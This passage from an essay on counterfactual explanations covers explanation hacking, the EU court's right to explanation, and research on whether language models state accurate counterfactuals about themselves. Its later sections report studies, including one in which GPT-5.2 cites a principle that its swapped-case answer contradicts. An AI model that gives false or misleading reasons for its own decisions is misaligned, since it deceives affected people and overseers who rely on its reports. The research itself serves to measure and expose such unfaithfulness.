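Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the search for useful advice makes this kind of omission more likely. In their example, a bank's model rejects a 65-year-old who would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 a year more. They stipulate that age weighed most in the decision and that the counterfactual about age was the closest to the decision boundary. But he can't become younger, so a search for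 changes he could make will return the counterfactual about debt and income.

They call the view that favours this answer "recourse-first". It holds that explanations people can act on are ethically preferable. Its defenders, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, argue that people need reliable knowledge of how to reverse decisions in order to plan their lives. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh defend an "understanding-first" view, under which the bank should tell the man about his age. They reply that knowing which possibilities are closed also helps people plan. A man who knows that his age counted against him can contest the decision, or try another bank before he spends years paying off debt to satisfy this one.

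They also argue that advice shifts responsibility onto the person who receives it. Suppose a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer broke safety regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed several fountain walls instead of keeping furniture and books along the walls. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that the example is silly, but it shows how a true counterfactual can lead people to blame the wrong party. Likewise, telling the 65-year-old to reduce his debt makes the refusal look like his problem and draws attention away from the bank's use of age.

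Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for searching through many possible counterfactuals until one suits somebody's interests. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers keep changing their analysis until a result becomes statistically significant. Unlike the deliberate cherry-picking discussed earlier, explanation hacking doesn't require dishonesty. A developer who sincerely wants to give applicants agreeable advice can end up discarding every counterfactual that mentions race or age. To prevent this, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want researchers to register their assumptions and methods in advance, as scientists do to prevent p-hacking, and to stop building interfaces that let people flip through candidate counterfactuals. They accept that a bank may give advice, but want it to call the advice a recommendation and always provide an explanation aimed at understanding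 as well.

How much a true counterfactual explains depends largely on whether the decision has a main reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh address the objection that every valid counterfactual gives a true reason. They reply that true reasons can still differ in importance, and that understanding means grasping the core dependencies rather than peripheral ones. For example, the moon's gravity has a tiny effect on a falling apple, but someone who mentions only the moon has not explained why the apple fell.

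This works well for the 65-year-old because the paper stipulates which feature mattered most. It works less well for the invented applicant. One of the paper's suggestions for finding the core is closeness to the decision boundary, which would select her postcode, the quirk or her savings, depending on how the lender scales the features. Another is to look for features that matter consistently across many people, which would probably select income, because every one of the lender's conditions includes it. Neither method reliably finds the postcode, which she may care about most. Her case seems to have no single core reason, and the lender could explain it fairly by telling her that a change in any one of three features would have been enough.

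Sullivan and Kasirzadeh concede that they have not worked out how to find core reasons and that counterfactual methods may prove unsuitable. If so, they would use other methods.

### When leaving something out is acceptable

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) answers Rudin's slogan that explanations must be wrong by pointing out that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Leaving them out is an idealization, a deliberate distortion that shows physicists what matters.

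Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms and later had to be dropped.

One standard she considers comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens: an idealization may omit or distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. For an explanation of a black box $b$, she turns this into a test. Let $X$ be all the input features and $I_e$ the ones that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

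$$b(X-Y)=b(X)\qquad\text{for every } Y\subset I_e,$$

which means that removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision unchanged.

Sullivan discusses this test in connection with LIME and SHAP, but it also shows what is wrong with the savings letter. If the applicant takes the letter to mean that only her savings mattered, she will infer that her postcode was irrelevant. But changing her postcode would have turned the refusal into an approval, so the letter fails on that reading. The letters about income and the one about the postcode fail for the same reason, since each leaves out features that could have reversed the decision. These failures do not make the point claim false. The rule "the lender refuses everybody in postcode group 0 with an income of at most 30 and savings of at most 5" passes because it leaves out nothing the model uses.

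Sullivan argues that which omissions are acceptable also depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to understand the model can ignore the tendency of income and savings to rise together if the model ignores it too, but advice has to take it into account to work in the world. Advice may leave out the central reasons for a decision, provided that the recipient knows it isn't an explanation of that decision. She objects to presenting advice as an explanation of the model, and to testing it by whether people understand the decision boundary. By her standard, the poor predictions in the 2021 experiment count against counterfactuals as explanations but not as advice.

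A clear label should in principle cancel the false implicature, though only a study could show whether applicants notice the label. It does not replace the missing explanation, because an applicant who receives the savings letter under the heading "advice" still doesn't know why the lender refused her.

### Sincere reasons and acceptable ones

Lawyers similarly worry that explanations produced afterwards are rationalisations. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call them "insincere-by-design". They imagine a defendant who asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everybody who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The defendant hadn't, so the clerk tells him that was why. The clerk has found a pattern that fits the data, but doesn't know whether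 the judge cared about diplomas. If everybody who got parole had happened to wear a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted equally well.

Babic and Cohen aim this criticism at LIME, SHAP and similar methods, and it doesn't apply to counterfactuals that somebody has checked. The lender can check its counterfactual by running its model again with savings of 20, but the clerk can't ask the judge to decide the same case again with a diploma added. Babic and Cohen want an algorithm's explanation to give reasons that causally connect its features to its prediction, and the savings letter gives one such reason.

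Another of their examples is closer to the problem with counterfactuals. A woman tells a man that she won't date anyone under six feet tall, and a month later he discovers that she is dating someone who is 5 feet 8. He can justly call her insincere, because she stated a rule and then broke it. Suppose she had said instead, "I would have seen you again if you had been six feet tall." The new boyfriend wouldn't prove this false, since he may have other qualities that make up for his height. The rejected man would probably still feel deceived.

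Some scholars doubt that sincerity is the right requirement. Babic and Cohen discuss Gillian Hadfield's view that a decision needs a justification, meaning reasons that follow the community's rules. These need not be the reasons that produced the decision, so a bank can cite any legitimate ground that fits the case, such as a low credit score. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants harsh sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never applies this ground to white defendants. The judge's stated reasons conceal discrimination even though each is acceptable on its own.

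The savings letter satisfies Hadfield's requirement, because low savings are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. Unlike the judge's excuse, it also gives a reason the decision depended on, but it can still omit the postcode. A true explanation that cites a legitimate reason can therefore leave out an illegitimate one that was just as decisive, and an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know about the illegitimate reason.

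Babic and Cohen propose using interpretable models where the law requires real reasons. They don't want to require such models everywhere, because they think this would sometimes reduce accuracy and hold back innovation. They tentatively support banning opaque models in some cases that involve democratic freedoms or procedural justice.

### Which question the letter answers

A defender of counterfactuals can reply that these critics fault an explanation for not answering a question it wasn't meant to answer. Whether the savings letter is a good answer depends on what the applicant asked.

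| Her question | What the savings letter gives her |
|---|---|
| What could I have changed to get the loan? | One complete answer |
| Why did you refuse me? | One of three features that could have reversed the decision |
| Did my postcode count against me? | No answer, though she may infer "no" |
| Would you refuse a similar applicant? | No answer |

This reply is good when the applicant chose the question. If she asked what she could do and received a workable answer, she has no grounds to complain that it left out her postcode. But refused applicants mostly ask why they were refused, and the lender can instead answer whichever more precise question has the least embarrassing answer. The reply therefore depends on someone other than the lender deciding what the applicant is entitled to know.

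### What the EU's highest court requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union partly decided this question for automated decisions under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the referring court in Vienna, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

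Wachter and colleagues believed in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no binding right to explanation, but the Court held that it does. It based this on their right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which it reads as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation is mainly meant to let them express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough. It must also let people understand which of their personal data the company used.

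The Court discusses something like counterfactuals in only one paragraph, where it says that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is encouraging for counterfactuals, but it isn't a general ruling that they are enough, because the Court left the finding to the Vienna court, limited the remark to profiling like that in CK's case, and did not include it in its formal answer.

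The remark also seems to describe more than one selected counterfactual. It refers to how far variations in the data would have mattered, which suggests that an explanation should cover the data the company took into account. In the preceding paragraph, the Court requires that people can understand which data those were. The savings letter would fail that requirement on its own, because the applicant wouldn't learn that the lender had used her postcode. The letter would come much closer if it listed her income, savings and postcode and stated what change in each would have reversed the decision. It still wouldn't reveal the order in which the lender's program checks them, but the Court apparently doesn't expect this, since it rejected step-by-step descriptions.

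The invented lender couldn't keep the postcode out of such a letter just by declaring its model secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that claims trade secrecy must disclose the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

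## Counterfactuals that language models state about themselves

Suppose the invented lender replaces its rules with a large language model, a network trained to continue text, and the model makes the same decisions. The applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 can ask the model what would have changed its answer. It replies that she would have got the loan with an income of 40. This sentence has the same form as the lender's letters, but it is false, because the model would still refuse her with that income. Nobody had submitted an application with that income before the model generated the reply.

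A lender computes a counterfactual by running its model on the changed application and reporting the output. A language model that answers a question about itself does not do this. Its reply amounts to a prediction of what the same model would output in another conversation, and this prediction can be wrong, just as a surrogate model's can. A counterfactual, however it is worded, is therefore exact only if someone has queried the model with the changed input.

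### Checking the model's reply

The applicant's question can be turned into a test with four steps:

1. Give the model an application and record its decision.
2. In the same conversation, ask it to change the application as little as possible so that its decision would be the opposite.
3. Submit the edited application in a new conversation that contains neither the first decision nor the request. If the decision flips, the point claim holds.
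4. Find out whether any application closer to the original also flips the decision. If none does, the minimality claim holds too.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran the first three steps on seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* Their six datasets covered decisions about people, census incomes, film reviews, financial tweets, logical relations between sentences, and school mathematics. Six of the seven models produced edits that worked at least 84% of the time on film reviews, but success rates on mathematics ranged from 0% to 13%.

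In one of the mathematics problems, somebody fills a box with sweets, and the answer is 16 pounds. The researchers asked a Llama model to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When the researchers gave it the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

Mathematics is a harsh test because the new answer has to be one particular number, and writing a problem with a chosen answer takes some skill at arithmetic. A model could therefore fail without being especially bad at predicting its own behavior.

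Using a new conversation in step 3 can greatly change the results. On the mathematics problems, one Mistral model never reached the target in a new conversation but reached it 86% of the time when the earlier exchange was still in view. This may be because the earlier exchange contained the target number. On the decisions about people, however, a Llama model's rate fell from 90% to 77% when the earlier exchange was present. An applicant who applies again starts a new conversation, so the relevant rates for her are those without the earlier exchange.

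### Valid edits and minimal edits

The fourth step is difficult for ordinary text because nobody can list every text that is closer to the original. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using three small prediction tasks with 1,600 to 1,936 possible inputs each. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. The researchers asked seven models about every possible input, so they could look up whether an edit changed a model's decision and which working edit was nearest to the original.

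Distance is the change in each feature divided by that feature's full range, averaged over all features. Each house had four features, including one to four bathrooms, so one extra bathroom counts as a distance of about 0.08. Excess distance is how much further a working edit went than the nearest working edit. The table averages the results over the seven models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

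| Task | Any edit: valid | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: valid | Smallest edit: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the researchers asked for any edit that would flip the decision, nearly all the edits worked, but they changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough, 46% of its edits were the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. o3 would price that house above $1.5 million, but anybody who knows that bigger houses cost more could have guessed that without knowing anything about o3.

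When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, most edits stopped short of the decision boundary, so they described approvals that the model would not give. The edits that worked were close to the smallest possible. On house prices, 40% of o3's edits worked, and 24% were the smallest possible. But a reader who sees only the reply can't tell a successful edit from a failed one.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the models performed poorly. Difficulty with the distance formula may have held back some models, but not o3, which picked the closest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials. They also read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B generated before answering. In these traces, the model compared candidate edits carefully but never considered whether it would change its own answer, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some external model. Instructing the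 model to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised the share of valid edits only from 21% to 23%. They suggest this is unsurprising because standard training does not reward a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The tasks were artificial, but they had only two to four features, so they should have been easier than assessing a real loan application.

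The experiment also shows how to get exact counterfactuals for a language model. The researchers queried the model on all the inputs and found the nearest edit in every case, without relying on the model's own explanations. A lender with a longer application form couldn't query the model on every possible application, but it could test the counterfactual the model suggests. If the model suggests an income of 100 and approves that application in a new conversation, the lender can try lower incomes until the model refuses one. The lender then has a tested counterfactual, though some other change could still be smaller.

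### Decisions that vary from run to run

One query to the lender's original rules settles a point claim permanently, but a language model's output usually depends partly on chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely one.

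Suppose the model approves an application with an income of 45 in 70% of runs. A single check will probably confirm that the applicant "would have got the loan", and three checks will all return approvals 34% of the time. Yet she would face a 30% chance of refusal if she applied with that income. Telling her "you would have got the loan" therefore claims more than the lender could truthfully report, which is either that the model approved the changed application once or, after many runs, how often it did so.

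A loan refusal can depend on random sampling in a single run, just as it can depend on the random seed used in training. A lender can remove the sampling randomness by setting the temperature to 0, or reduce it by taking the majority decision of many runs. The lender then has to check the counterfactual with the same procedure it uses for real applications.

Randomness explains only part of the failures in the 2025 experiment. Six of the seven models ran at a temperature of 0. The seventh, o3, allowed only a temperature of 1, and because the table held one answer per input, some of its apparent failures may have been due to chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times and sampled answers at a temperature of 1. The decisions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all 50 wordings. But a minimal counterfactual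 belongs in that band, so an exact search would tend to return the inputs on which the model is least consistent.

### Explanations that help an observer predict the model

A model that can't locate its own decision boundary may still produce useful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests ordinary written explanations instead of counterfactuals, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs.

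Their test gives an observer one case, the model's answer to it, and a second case that differs in at most two features. The observer predicts the model's answer to the second case, first without the model's explanation of its first answer and then with it. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

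If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 75% to 82%, that is 7 of the 25 percentage points available, so the NSG is 28%. An NSG of 100% means every prediction is correct with the explanation, and a negative NSG means the explanation makes the predictions less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five language models served as the observer. Explanations improved the observer's predictions for every model tested, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The average NSG was highest for predictions about diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

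This is consistent with the 2025 results. An explanation that mentions a patient's age and chest pain can help an observer guess the model's answer for an older patient, even if the explanation doesn't state the age at which the answer changes and the observer can't infer it. The 2026 test also grouped numerical features into bands, so it didn't cover exact thresholds.

Much of the benefit doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues reasonably interpret this drop as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but explanations from an outside model still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, presumably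 by giving sensible reasons for the answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations helped both people and language models acting as judges to predict a model's answers. They tested explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points but a stronger judge's by only about 15, because the stronger judge could already predict more of the answers. The gains also depended on how they altered the questions, so a single figure for how much explanations help reflects the test as well as the explanations.

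Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a dilemma where doing nothing kills four men and swerving kills four women. It chose to do nothing and explained this by a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

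The second answer, a counterfactual obtained by querying the model, shows that the principle in the explanation did not govern both choices. Counterfactual queries can thus expose a false reason that a model gives for its own decision, although ruling out chance here would take repeated runs.

Randomness in a model's answers also limits how well any observer can predict them. An observer who always guessed the model's most common answer to each question would reach an NSG of 77.8% for one Qwen model and 91.0% for one Gemma model. The explanations achieved about 35% for both, so randomness is not the main obstacle. The limits the paper acknowledges include that its observers were weaker than the best models available, that its main results cover only two-way classification, and that an average gives no assurance about the worst cases. It also leaves open whether explanations would remain useful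 if a model had an incentive to hide its reasoning.

### Letting one model write the text and another answer

The strongest defence of counterfactuals for text models uses a language model only to write the changed text. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) then run the model they want to explain on that text. Suppose a classifier predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and one review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. The language model rewrites the review so that the waiter is friendly and the rest stays the same. The difference between the classifier's ratings of the two versions estimates the effect of service. A poor edit could distort this estimate, but the method doesn't rely on the language model to predict the rating.

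The true quantity of interest is the causal concept effect. For a model $f$ and a concept $T$, such as service, it is the average difference in output between setting the concept to a new value $t'$ and setting it to the old value $t$:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(T,t,t')=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\mid do(T=t')\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\mid do(T=t)\bigr].$$

The $do$ means that the concept changes while its usual causes stay the same. Simply comparing reviews of good and bad service would be different, because restaurants with good service often have good food too.

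An explanation method gives each change of concept $C$ a score $S(C)$. Gat and colleagues call the method order-faithful if its expected scores always rank two changes in the same order as their true effects:

$$\mathbb E[S(C_1)]>\mathbb E[S(C_2)]\iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1)>\mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2).$$

Methods based on approximate counterfactuals are provably always order-faithful. This guarantee provably fails for non-causal methods, which use only the observed texts, their concept values and the model's outputs. For any such method and any process that generates texts, a small modification of the process and a suitable model will make the method rank two changes in the wrong order.

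Suppose a classifier's rating depends heavily on food, slightly on noise and not at all on decor. If restaurants with good food usually have good decor, reviews that praise the decor will get much higher ratings, and a method that only compares reviews will rank decor above noise. Rewriting the comments on decor and rerunning the classifier would show that decor has no effect. The general proof similarly adds a hidden common cause that reverses the true order of effects without changing the data the method uses.

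The positive half of the theorem depends on an assumption about the edited texts. If $x^*$ is the perfect counterfactual text and $\tilde x$ is the edited one, then

$$f(\tilde x)=f(x^*)+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb E[\varepsilon]=0.$$

Individual edits may be bad, as long as their errors cancel out on average. The estimated effects and their order are then right on average. The method also needs a correct diagram of which concepts influence which others, and it must be possible to work out the effect from that diagram.

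The ranking depends mostly on the assumption about errors, which can easily fail. Suppose that improving the food really adds 1.0 stars to the rating and improving the service adds 0.8. If the language model makes the whole review warmer whenever it rewrites the service, adding another 0.3 stars, the estimate for service is 1.1 and service wrongly ranks above food. Averaging over more edits doesn't help, because they all share the bias. An equal bias for both concepts would not change the ranking. The error is also defined by the explained model's output, so edits that are unbiased for one classifier may be biased for another that reacts more strongly to tone.

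The experiments support the method but don't confirm the assumption. Gat and colleagues compared estimates from machine-written edits with estimates from human-written ones, for five models that rate restaurant reviews. With one edit per review, ChatGPT's average error was 0.30 when its prompt included a few examples. Using an existing review with the right properties instead gave an error of 0.52 with their best matching method and 0.66 when they chose the review at random. Using ten ChatGPT edits per review reduced the error only to 0.28. If the errors were independent and cancelled out, ten edits should have reduced the error far more. Either the edits share some bias or much of the remaining error comes from the human-written texts, which are also approximations.

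A text edit can also be unrealistic or change too little. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked GPT-4 to make a patient's cough milder and told it that a cough can affect a sore throat. One edit also made the sore throat milder, and another left it unchanged. The researchers therefore recommend generating several edits, but acknowledge that the language model may produce such side effects at the wrong frequency.

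Order-faithfulness is a stronger result than a true point claim because it concerns which concepts matter more across many texts. But it applies only to averages, so it doesn't guarantee the right ranking for a particular review. Gat and colleagues describe it as necessary for faithfulness, so faithfulness may require more. The two bank programs that check missed payments and debts in a different order would have identical causal effects, so an order-faithful method would give them the same ranking.
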